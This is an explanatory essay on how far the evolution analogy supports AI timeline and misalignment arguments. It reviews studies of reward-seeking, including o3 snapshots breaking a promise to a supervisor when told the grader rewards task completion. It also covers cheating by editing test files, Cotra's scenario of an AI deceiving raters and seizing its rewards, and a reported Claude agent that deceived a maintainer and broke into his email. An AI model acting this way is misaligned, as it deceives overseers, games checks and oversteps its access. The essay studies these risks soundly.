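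In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) produced a proxy in a language model and measured its spread. They trained a small, half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint about which option was correct, supposedly from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In separate runs the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and another set of runs had no hints.

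Training lasted 100 steps, with 16 new questions at each step. The researchers then gave the models 512 questions with wrong hints, and changed each hint from one wrong option to another to see whether the answer changed too. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. For models trained with less accurate hints, or with none, changing the hint made almost no difference to the answers. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so the models learned to follow hints only where doing so was better than guessing.

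The models increasingly agreed with people because agreement often accompanied a correct answer, although nobody rewarded them for agreeing. They continued to agree when the hints became useless.

Soubki and colleagues describe the spread with an equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 to track changes in genes. For a trait that one can read off from the answers themselves, it says

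change in the trait's average level = Cov(*w*, *s*).

Here *s* is how strongly an answer shows the trait, *w* is the factor by which a training step multiplies the answer's probability, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. Suppose half of a model's answers follow the hint, and a training step makes each of these 10% more probable and each of the others 10% less probable. The covariance is 0.05, so the share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50% to 55%. In the arithmetic experiment, estimates from the equation came within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the hint.

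An equation from evolutionary biology works well for AI training, but it holds for any process that makes some members of a population more common and others less. Its success therefore doesn't show that training shapes goals as natural selection does. Soubki and colleagues present it as a way to account for changes between two points in training, and it can't forecast the rest of a run without further assumptions. It does confirm a point Pope had made about human evolution. If no answer shows a trait, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread, however useful it would be.

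### AIs that pursue the score

Most people who learn about natural selection don't start trying to spread their genes, but an AI might aim for a high score. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates this tendency, called reward-seeking, from reward-hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. An AI can do either without the other.

| | Behaves as intended | Takes an unintended shortcut |
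|---|---|---|
| Works out what will score well | Leaves the tests of its code alone because a grader would probably notice cheating | Cheats on the tests after working out that this will score higher |
| Doesn't think about the score | Simply solves the task | Drives a boat in circles in a racing game because this happened to earn points |

If we replace the score with genetic fitness, humans belong mostly in the bottom row. Examples of reward hacking alone don't show which row an AI belongs in. For instance, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four games with built-in loopholes, which models often learned to exploit. The models could have learned these exploits as habits, without pursuing the score itself.

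Reward-seeking is hard to detect because an AI that wants a high score and an AI that wants what its developers want usually act the same way. They behave differently only when the grader, the automated process that scores an AI's work, rewards something the developers don't want. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, created this conflict by changing what models believed about the grader.

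Researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, blog posts and news articles, about what various parties prefer. For one copy of a model, the documents described a grader that prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users who prefer single ones. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy mostly uses the quotation marks its grader prefers, the model is following the grader. The documents never described how AIs behave, so they gave the models no behaviour to imitate.

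Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. Describing one party's preferences at a time didn't work in an early trial. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured one style of code, inferred that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. Giving two parties opposite preferences prevents this kind of inference.

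Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the user version appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers think that version had learned its preference less firmly.

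Then they applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They made 36 altered copies of each snapshot, one for each combination of three coding style features, six pairings of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law) and two directions of preference. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the latest snapshot tended to side with the grader more than the earliest did. The model's preferences among the other three parties changed much less, so it wasn't just becoming more responsive to whatever it had read.

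A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. Another set described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
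|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early snapshot and about 68 for the late one. The late snapshot already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. In that condition, the model usually kept its promise even though the leaders supposedly wanted the task finished. A test in which the model could falsify a report gave a similar pattern.

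### How this differs from the human case

Learning what a grader favours had a large effect on the late version of o3, and the effect grew as training went on, whereas most people are little affected by learning what natural selection favours.

According to the misalignment argument, trained AIs will not pursue their training objective. The o3 results are evidence of misalignment, because the model broke promises that its developers wanted it to keep. But they are also evidence against the argument's conclusion, because the model seems to have moved towards its training objective, which was not quite what the developers wanted. This is closer to the outer alignment problem than to the inner one.

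A model might also pursue a high score as a means to something else, such as preventing developers from changing its goals. Its deeper goal could then be a proxy like those humans have, concealed by its interest in the score. Højmark and colleagues say their method can't distinguish this from pursuing the score for its own sake. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes people who saw o3's reasoning and concluded that it just wanted reward on the current task, which they found less concerning. A researcher who had studied the model replied, "we can't tell what it is".

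Even an AI that wants a score for its own sake could want it in several ways. For example, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes an AI that wants a high reward for the whole task from one that cares about the return on each action. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also from Redwood Research, reports that current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well, including downplaying problems in their work. It calls this motive "fitness-seeking" and argues that misalignment in practice increasingly looks like this. If so, the typical misaligned AI increasingly resembles a hypothetical human who cares about genetic fitness for its own sake.

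Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading in those episodes. This is weaker evidence of an interest in grading than the o3 experiment, because a model can notice a grader without trying to please it.

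### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Training models on tasks with loopholes seems to make them pursue high scores more in general. Redwood Research trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the files used to test their code. Højmark and colleagues then tested both for reward-seeking, using documents that didn't mention this kind of cheating. When gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat, the average shift in its coding style towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

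The variety of tasks may matter too. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at tasks during training. A trick that works on only one kind of task has about 1,000 chances to be reinforced if there are ten kinds, but only about ten if there are a thousand. The habit of working out what the grader wants has 10,000 chances in either case. Planning was more useful than fixed habits in Hubinger and colleagues' model for the same reason.

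*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a simplified mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at first, provided that the training is varied enough. When the variety needed is plotted against the initial frequency of reward-seeking, with both on logarithmic scales, the result is roughly a straight line. Each tenfold drop in that frequency therefore requires variety to increase by a roughly constant factor.

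Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, also tested it on real models. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

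The traits in such theories needn't be complete goals. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing models in terms of smaller computations that influence what an AI does and that training can strengthen or weaken. One AI could have a habit of trying to please graders in programming tasks and a different habit in conversation. Højmark and colleagues also expect reward-seeking to depend on the situation, and they measured it only on coding tasks and a few tests of honesty.

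Our ancestors lived in varied environments too but, as Pope pointed out, they had no concept of genetic fitness. A language model has usually been trained on text about graders and reinforcement learning before anyone starts rewarding it. This could explain why AIs might come to pursue the score when humans didn't pursue fitness, and it suggests that the problem may grow as models learn more about their own training.

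Reward-seeking also makes the standard remedy for proxies less useful. Moving the coin around would teach the CoinRun player to look for the coin. A reward-seeking model would also look for the coin, but only because doing so scores well, and training would not push it toward a different motive. Højmark and colleagues fear that safety training could fail in the same way, by teaching such a model what graders look for in safety tests.

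### Results that point the other way

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the o3 study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear, which is good news about Olmo and a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking. One failure to repeat the o3 results matters because they come from a single training run.

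It doesn't show that the o3 results were wrong, though. The two models had different training, and Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work reliably. They had warned that finding nothing in a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't work well on it. The arithmetic experiment is also somewhat encouraging, since the habit of following hints didn't develop where hints were no better than guesses.

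People also rarely use models like the late snapshot of o3, because companies give models safety training before releasing them. Schoen, who worked on the o3 study, attributes the better behaviour of released Claude models to this training. He expects that an earlier version of Claude, allowed to reward-hack and not given this training, would behave much like o3. If he is right, reinforcement learning can create the problem and later training can at least reduce how often it appears. Barnett and colleagues similarly argue that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released models, noticed problems and fixed them, without any single solution to alignment.

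*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) describes most current language models as pretty well aligned. Evan Hubinger, who wrote it, helped develop the misalignment argument, led the 2019 paper on inner alignment, and now works at Anthropic. He compares what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection with what a typical human would want, and says he would probably choose Claude, though it would be close. He is still very worried about future models.

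His position is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the misalignment argument, in which training almost never produces the intended goals. It fits a weaker version, in which developers often get roughly what they want from current models but have no assurance that this will continue. The o3 experiment makes that worry more concrete, because a change in the model's beliefs about its grader changed whether it kept a promise. But the experiment involved short tasks and a model without real power, so S.K.'s objection applies to alarming results as well as reassuring ones.

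### Timelines without evolution

Abilities are easier to test than goals. Proving a theorem is enough to establish that a model can prove it, but researchers can't tell why a model kept a promise just from seeing it do so. Direct evidence has therefore replaced the evolution analogy more completely in arguments about timelines than in arguments about misalignment.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Pope and Mowshowitz had argued from human history about whether this kind of feedback could speed up progress, and METR's estimate is evidence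 that it already has. A doubling is much less than the jump Pope attributes to human culture, but the estimate only covers progress up to October 2026.

Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast the following month. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. That progress is stronger evidence about work whose results a computer can check than about work that is hard to grade, so the forecast depends on how well it carries over to the harder-to-grade work.

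Neither assessment depends on how lucky evolution was or on Cotra's estimate of how much computation it used. Someone who rejected every comparison between evolution and engineering would have no reason to change METR's figure and would still have to explain the progress in mathematics.

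## How far one doubt moves both beliefs

For people who still base their expectations about AI on evolution, the effect of a doubt depends on which doubt it is.

| Reason for doubt | Timeline argument | Misalignment argument |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution may have been extremely lucky | Much weaker | Slightly weaker |
| Evolution and engineers use computing too differently to compare | Weaker as a guide to dates | No effect |
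| A genome stores far less than a neural network | Stronger | Weaker or stronger |
| Evolution is a two-level search, and AI training mostly isn't | Stronger | Weaker |
| AI developers are more like animal breeders | Slightly stronger | Weaker |
| Human population growth makes evolution a success | No effect | Slightly weaker, mainly as a reason to expect disaster |

Luck is the only doubt in the table that clearly weakens both arguments. The points about two-level search and breeding each strengthen one argument and weaken the other.

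Weakening an argument doesn't necessarily change a belief, because most people have other reasons for what they expect. A small model helps separate the two effects.

### A model with one shared assumption

Let *s* be the probability that AI training resembles natural selection in the relevant way. Suppose that advanced AI arrives early, say by 2035, with probability *a*₁ if the resemblance holds and *a*₀ if it doesn't. Likewise, the AI is misaligned with probability *b*₁ if the resemblance holds and *b*₀ if it doesn't. Suppose also that the resemblance is the only link between the two outcomes, so that anyone who knew whether it held would learn nothing about misalignment from the date. Then

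P(early) = *s a*₁ + (1 − *s*) *a*₀

P(misaligned) = *s b*₁ + (1 − *s*) *b*₀

P(early and misaligned) = *s a*₁*b*₁ + (1 − *s*) *a*₀*b*₀.

The covariance is the third probability minus the product of the first two. It is zero when learning about one outcome reveals nothing about the other. Multiplying out the product gives

*s*² *a*₁*b*₁ + *s*(1 − *s*)(*a*₁*b*₀ + *a*₀*b*₁) + (1 − *s*)² *a*₀*b*₀.

Now subtract this from the third probability. The term *a*₁*b*₁ keeps a coefficient of *s* − *s*², which equals *s*(1 − *s*). The term *a*₀*b*₀ keeps (1 − *s*) − (1 − *s*)², which also equals *s*(1 − *s*). So

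covariance = *s*(1 − *s*)(*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₀*b*₀ − *a*₁*b*₀ − *a*₀*b*₁) = *s*(1 − *s*)(*a*₁ − *a*₀)(*b*₁ − *b*₀).

If either belief doesn't depend on the resemblance, one of the last two factors is zero, so the covariance is zero too. If the resemblance makes one outcome more likely and the other less likely, the covariance is negative.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Someone thinks early AI is 70% likely if training resembles natural selection and 60% likely if it doesn't. They consider misalignment 60% likely in the first case and 30% likely in the second. They start out 60% confident that training resembles natural selection, then drop to 20% after reading some criticism.

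| | *s* = 0.6 | *s* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early AI | 66% | 62% |
| Misalignment | 48% | 36% |
| Early AI, if *a*₁ and *a*₀ trade places | 64% | 68% |

The criticism lowers the person's estimate for misalignment by 12 percentage points and their estimate for early AI by only 4. In the last row, the person thinks a close resemblance would delay AI, perhaps because engineers would need about as much computing as evolution did. The same criticism now makes them expect AI sooner, while their estimate for misalignment still falls by 12 points.

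The two beliefs are only weakly correlated in this example. At *s* = 0.6 the covariance is 0.0072, and the correlation, which rescales the covariance to run from −1 to 1, is about 0.03. If this person learned for certain that AI would come early, they should raise their estimate for misalignment from 48% to only 49%. The correlation would be modest even for someone who relied on evolution far more heavily. If they gave the resemblance a 50% chance of holding, and it raised both probabilities from 20% to 80%, the correlation would be 0.36.

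A person's beliefs can move a lot even when the covariance is low. With the original figures and 99% confidence in the resemblance, the covariance is only about 0.0003, because *s*(1 − *s*) is tiny. But if that person became equally sure that there was no resemblance, their estimate for misalignment would fall by 29 points. The shift is large because it depends on how far they change their mind, whereas the covariance depends on how unsure they are now.

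### Two resemblances instead of one

The model's main fault is that it uses a single probability, *s*, for both arguments. The timeline argument depends on what engineers can find, and the misalignment argument depends on how training shapes goals. Someone can think the evolution analogy holds for one but not the other, and the model can't represent that view.

Let *t* be the probability of the resemblance that matters for timelines and *g* the probability of the one that matters for goals. If early AI depends only on the former and misalignment only on the latter, then

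covariance = (*a*₁ − *a*₀)(*b*₁ − *b*₀) × [P(both resemblances hold) − *t g*].

If the two resemblances are the same, the bracket equals *s*(1 − *s*) and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If they are unrelated, the bracket is zero, and a person can be unsure about both resemblances without their two beliefs being connected.

The bracket can also be negative, because some facts about gradient descent count for one resemblance and against the other. Someone who learns that gradient descent calculates which way to adjust every parameter, whereas selection works only on genes, might raise *t* from 0.6 to 0.8, since engineers now seem better at searching than evolution, and lower *g* from 0.6 to 0.4, since the method seems less like selection. With the same invented figures as before, early AI rises from 66% to 68% and misalignment falls from 48% to 42%, a pair of changes that no value of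 the single *s* would produce.

Even *t* combines the claim that engineers can build intelligence with the claim that the amount of computing evolution used is evidence about how much they will need. Yudkowsky accepts the first claim and rejects the second.

### Whether Yudkowsky can keep half of the analogy

Yudkowsky dismisses estimates of how much computation evolution used, but he still uses evolution to predict misalignment. This could look like keeping whichever half of the analogy suits him. He can coherently accept one resemblance and reject the other, but he needs a reason for treating them differently.

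In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that anyone who knew in detail how evolution and engineers use computation would see that comparing the amounts was useless, and that not knowing the details doesn't make the comparison any better. As he puts it, "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". A critic can use the same reasoning against the misalignment argument. Nobody knows in detail how selection produced human motives, or how gradient descent would produce an AI's, so perhaps anyone who did know would reject that comparison too. Pope thinks the two-level search is a detail that justifies rejecting it.

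How far one doubt about the analogy moves both beliefs depends on how much Yudkowsky infers from evolution. A forecast requires a number from evolution to apply to AI, which is a much stronger assumption than a modest lesson about goals requires. In an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares keep one similarity between evolution and AI training, in that both blindly adjust something inside a system until its outward behaviour meets some requirement. If selecting on behaviour did not determine a system's goals in evolution, the same could be true in AI training. They also warn against looser comparisons, such as ranking the language models of early 2023 at the level of an insect or a lizard, and recommend using even narrow analogies with care. Yudkowsky's position is consistent if he draws only this limited lesson from evolution.

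The analogy would be harder to defend if Yudkowsky used humans to estimate how often training goes wrong. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* argues that one thing can provide a base rate for another only if the two are similar enough. Being nearly certain that training will produce the wrong goals is a claim about frequency, and one species that evolved under natural selection can't establish that frequency by his own standard. His confidence has to rest mostly on other reasons, including his argument about what happens when an AI reflects on its goals.

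Rejecting the computing estimates didn't make Yudkowsky expect AI any later. He recalls someone who, in about 2006, estimated that evolution had used around 10^43 operations and concluded that AI wasn't coming any time soon. Yudkowsky thought the figure was bound to be too high, because it described what engineers would need if they had no idea how to design a mind, and they would learn more every year. He still thinks people will build general AI eventually, partly because brains show that the problem can be solved, but he denies that we can use biology to predict when.

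### Cotra's argument from training incentives

Cotra made roughly the opposite choice, using evolution in her forecast of when AI would arrive but hardly at all in her argument about misalignment. Her *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), which came two years after the forecast, describes a hypothetical company called Magma that trains a network called Alex to do scientific research. Alex first learns to predict what comes next in text and video, then to imitate people working at a computer. Magma then trains Alex with reinforcement learning on a huge variety of tasks, and many of the rewards come from people who rate its work.

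Ajeya Cotra assumed that Magma, a hypothetical AI company, races to build the most powerful AI it can and takes only obvious safety precautions. She also assumed that training a model with human feedback on many kinds of tasks is enough to produce an AI that can do science and overpower humanity. If all of this is true, she thinks an AI takeover is more likely than not. She wasn't predicting these exact events, and she expected AI to develop more gradually.

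Cotra argues that to be useful, Alex has to understand machine learning and the people it works with, so it will also understand its own training. It will then notice that its raters make mistakes. In Cotra's example, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would score better by hiding this than by being honest. Today's raters surely have some false beliefs too, and biases that a clever AI could exploit. Alex would therefore score highest by deceiving its raters whenever that raises its score and being honest otherwise, which Cotra calls "playing the training game".

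Magma will try to stop this. It can hire more careful raters, set traps that give Alex a chance to cheat, and punish any deception it finds. Cotra expects these measures to get rid of nearly all the bad behaviour that people can detect. But Alex would still get the most reward by working out what its raters will notice, so better raters would only make that harder to do. Punishing a failed attempt to gain power might teach Alex to wait for a better chance.

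The danger comes once Magma puts Alex to work. Perhaps millions of copies do research much faster than people can, and the staff gradually lose track of what is going on. As long as people control the rewards, pleasing them is the best way to get a high score. Once the copies are powerful enough, they could score higher by seizing control of whatever sets the rewards and keeping people away from it.

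Alex's case differs sharply from the story about humans and contraception, because Alex becomes dangerous by continuing, after its situation changes, to do what its training rewarded. Cotra points out that better generalization, which fixes many ordinary safety problems, would make this one worse.

She uses evolution to illustrate the possibility that Alex might not care about reward. Training might instead leave it with a jumble of motives, much as humans ended up wanting companionship, money and prestige instead of genetic fitness. She still expects a takeover, because most motives would be easier to satisfy if people weren't in charge. Alex could turn out to want to help people, but she sees little reason to count on it, because many other motives would have produced the same behavior in training.

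Because she expects trouble in both cases, her conclusion hardly depends on whether AIs turn out like humans. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a takeover is 60% likely if Alex pursues reward and 50% likely if it has other goals. Raising the chance that it pursues reward from 20% to 80%, which amounts to abandoning the comparison with humans, would raise the overall risk only from 52% to 58%.

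Some people told Cotra that honesty or obedience might be a simpler strategy for training to find. She replied that it would be risky to rely on training favouring a strategy that consistently scores lower than an obvious alternative. Her reply is fair for strategies that an AI can easily find, but it is weaker if raters rarely make mistakes an AI could exploit. The experiment on OpenAI's o3 supports the early part of her argument, since the late version of the model changed its behaviour a great deal when it learned what its grader rewarded. The experiment provides no direct evidence for the last part, where the AI takes over.

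Cotra also foresaw that ordinary evidence might not settle the matter. If researchers train away bad behaviour until none appears, optimists will think the methods work, and pessimists will suspect the AI has learned what the tests measure.

### Pope and Christiano

Pope rejects evolution as evidence about both how fast AI will progress and whether it will be misaligned. In the model, this makes *s* close to zero, so evolution barely connects his beliefs about the two. He bases those beliefs instead on what is known about training AIs.

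In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope argues that humans became good at so many things because science kept giving them new kinds of things to learn from. He therefore doesn't expect AIs to suddenly become more general without new data to match. He is more concerned about AIs that choose or write their own training data. He thinks models get their values mostly from data, so a feedback loop could move those values away from human ones, though he considers this risk manageable. Neither the concern nor the reassurance depends on the evolution analogy.

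Christiano also considers natural selection a weak analogy for AI training, yet he is now far more alarmed than Pope was. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he opened by warning of a high risk that AI will take over within three years. By a takeover he means that AIs pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that people who want to stop them are as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

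The reasons in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) are about training. Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AIs on people's ratings of their answers. He and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton now describe it as a temporary fix, because it rewards an AI for getting a high score instead of for helping, and AIs are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second agent to pose as a user and argue that the code was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

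The incident is good evidence that an AI will sometimes deceive people to finish a task. The agent's goal is less clear. It might have been pursuing a high score, or it might have learned to treat obstacles as things to get around. Either way, the example is about what training rewards, and it would be just as worrying if humans had turned out to be devoted to spreading their genes.

Little follows from rejecting the analogy. Pope and Christiano both doubt that natural selection is a good model for AI training, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is because they have different views of what training does.

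### When speed itself is the danger

The model leaves out a connection between Christiano's two expectations. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), he gives about a one-in-three chance that developers will have superintelligence within a year if they don't slow down. He puts the risk of a takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them much. He expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AIs will work out a solution while they are rapidly improving, which leaves people very little time to notice if that work is going wrong.

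On this view, early AI is more likely to be misaligned because it is early. That breaks the model's assumption that the resemblance to evolution is the only link between the two. Return to the invented example with *s* = 0.6, and suppose that, whether or not the resemblance holds, misalignment is 10 percentage points more likely if AI comes early than if it comes late. Leave all the other probabilities as they were. The extra covariance is the average of *a*(1 − *a*) over the two cases, multiplied by 0.1:

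0.1 × (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.0222.

This is about three times the 0.0072 that comes from evolution. Together they raise the correlation from 0.03 to about 0.12. So even a small effect of haste could matter more than the shared analogy, and it would remain for someone who had dismissed the evolution analogy entirely.

A doubt about timelines can also affect a belief about misalignment indirectly. Someone who decided that evolution had been extremely lucky, and so expected AI later, might also have more hope that people would have time to make it safe. This indirect effect would usually be small. In the example, lowering the chance of early AI by 20 percentage points would lower the chance of misalignment by only 2.

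### What surveys reveal about people's reasons

Surveys don't seem to have separately measured how many people rely on evolution for either belief. They have mostly asked broader questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts about their disagreements over the chance of a catastrophe. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues, describes a structured debate between 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the risk AI poses over the next century. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the debate in April and May 2023, after a tournament the previous year had found large disagreements between experts and general forecasters.

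The closest evidence of how much people rely on the evolution analogy is that Cotra's report influenced many people's timeline forecasts. But the evolution anchor barely affected the middle of her own forecast, so people could have relied heavily on the report but very little on evolution.

For misalignment there are only scattered testimonies. One reader of Pope's essay wrote that the essay had made them stop using the usual evolution analogies and think instead about how the human reward system leads people to value things. They didn't mention becoming more or less worried, and a change in the evidence someone uses need not change their conclusion. They were also still undecided about whether it matters that gradient descent gives an AI far more feedback than evolution gave the human reward system.

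A survey could measure the effect directly by asking people how likely they think early AI and misalignment are, then how likely they would think each was if they became sure that training shapes goals quite differently from selection. A separate question could ask for the same estimates on the supposition that evolution's success had been a fluke. The answers could replace the model's invented values for the *a*s and *b*s.

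People may be poor judges of what would change their minds, so an experiment would be better than asking them. Researchers could give half the participants a strong criticism of the analogy and the other half something unrelated, then compare the two groups' estimates of the chances of early AI and of misalignment. If estimates typically vary by about 30 percentage points from person to person, detecting a 12-point drop in the average for misalignment would take roughly 100 people per group, and detecting a 4-point change in the average for early AI would take nearly 900. A debate among 22 people is far too small to detect either change.
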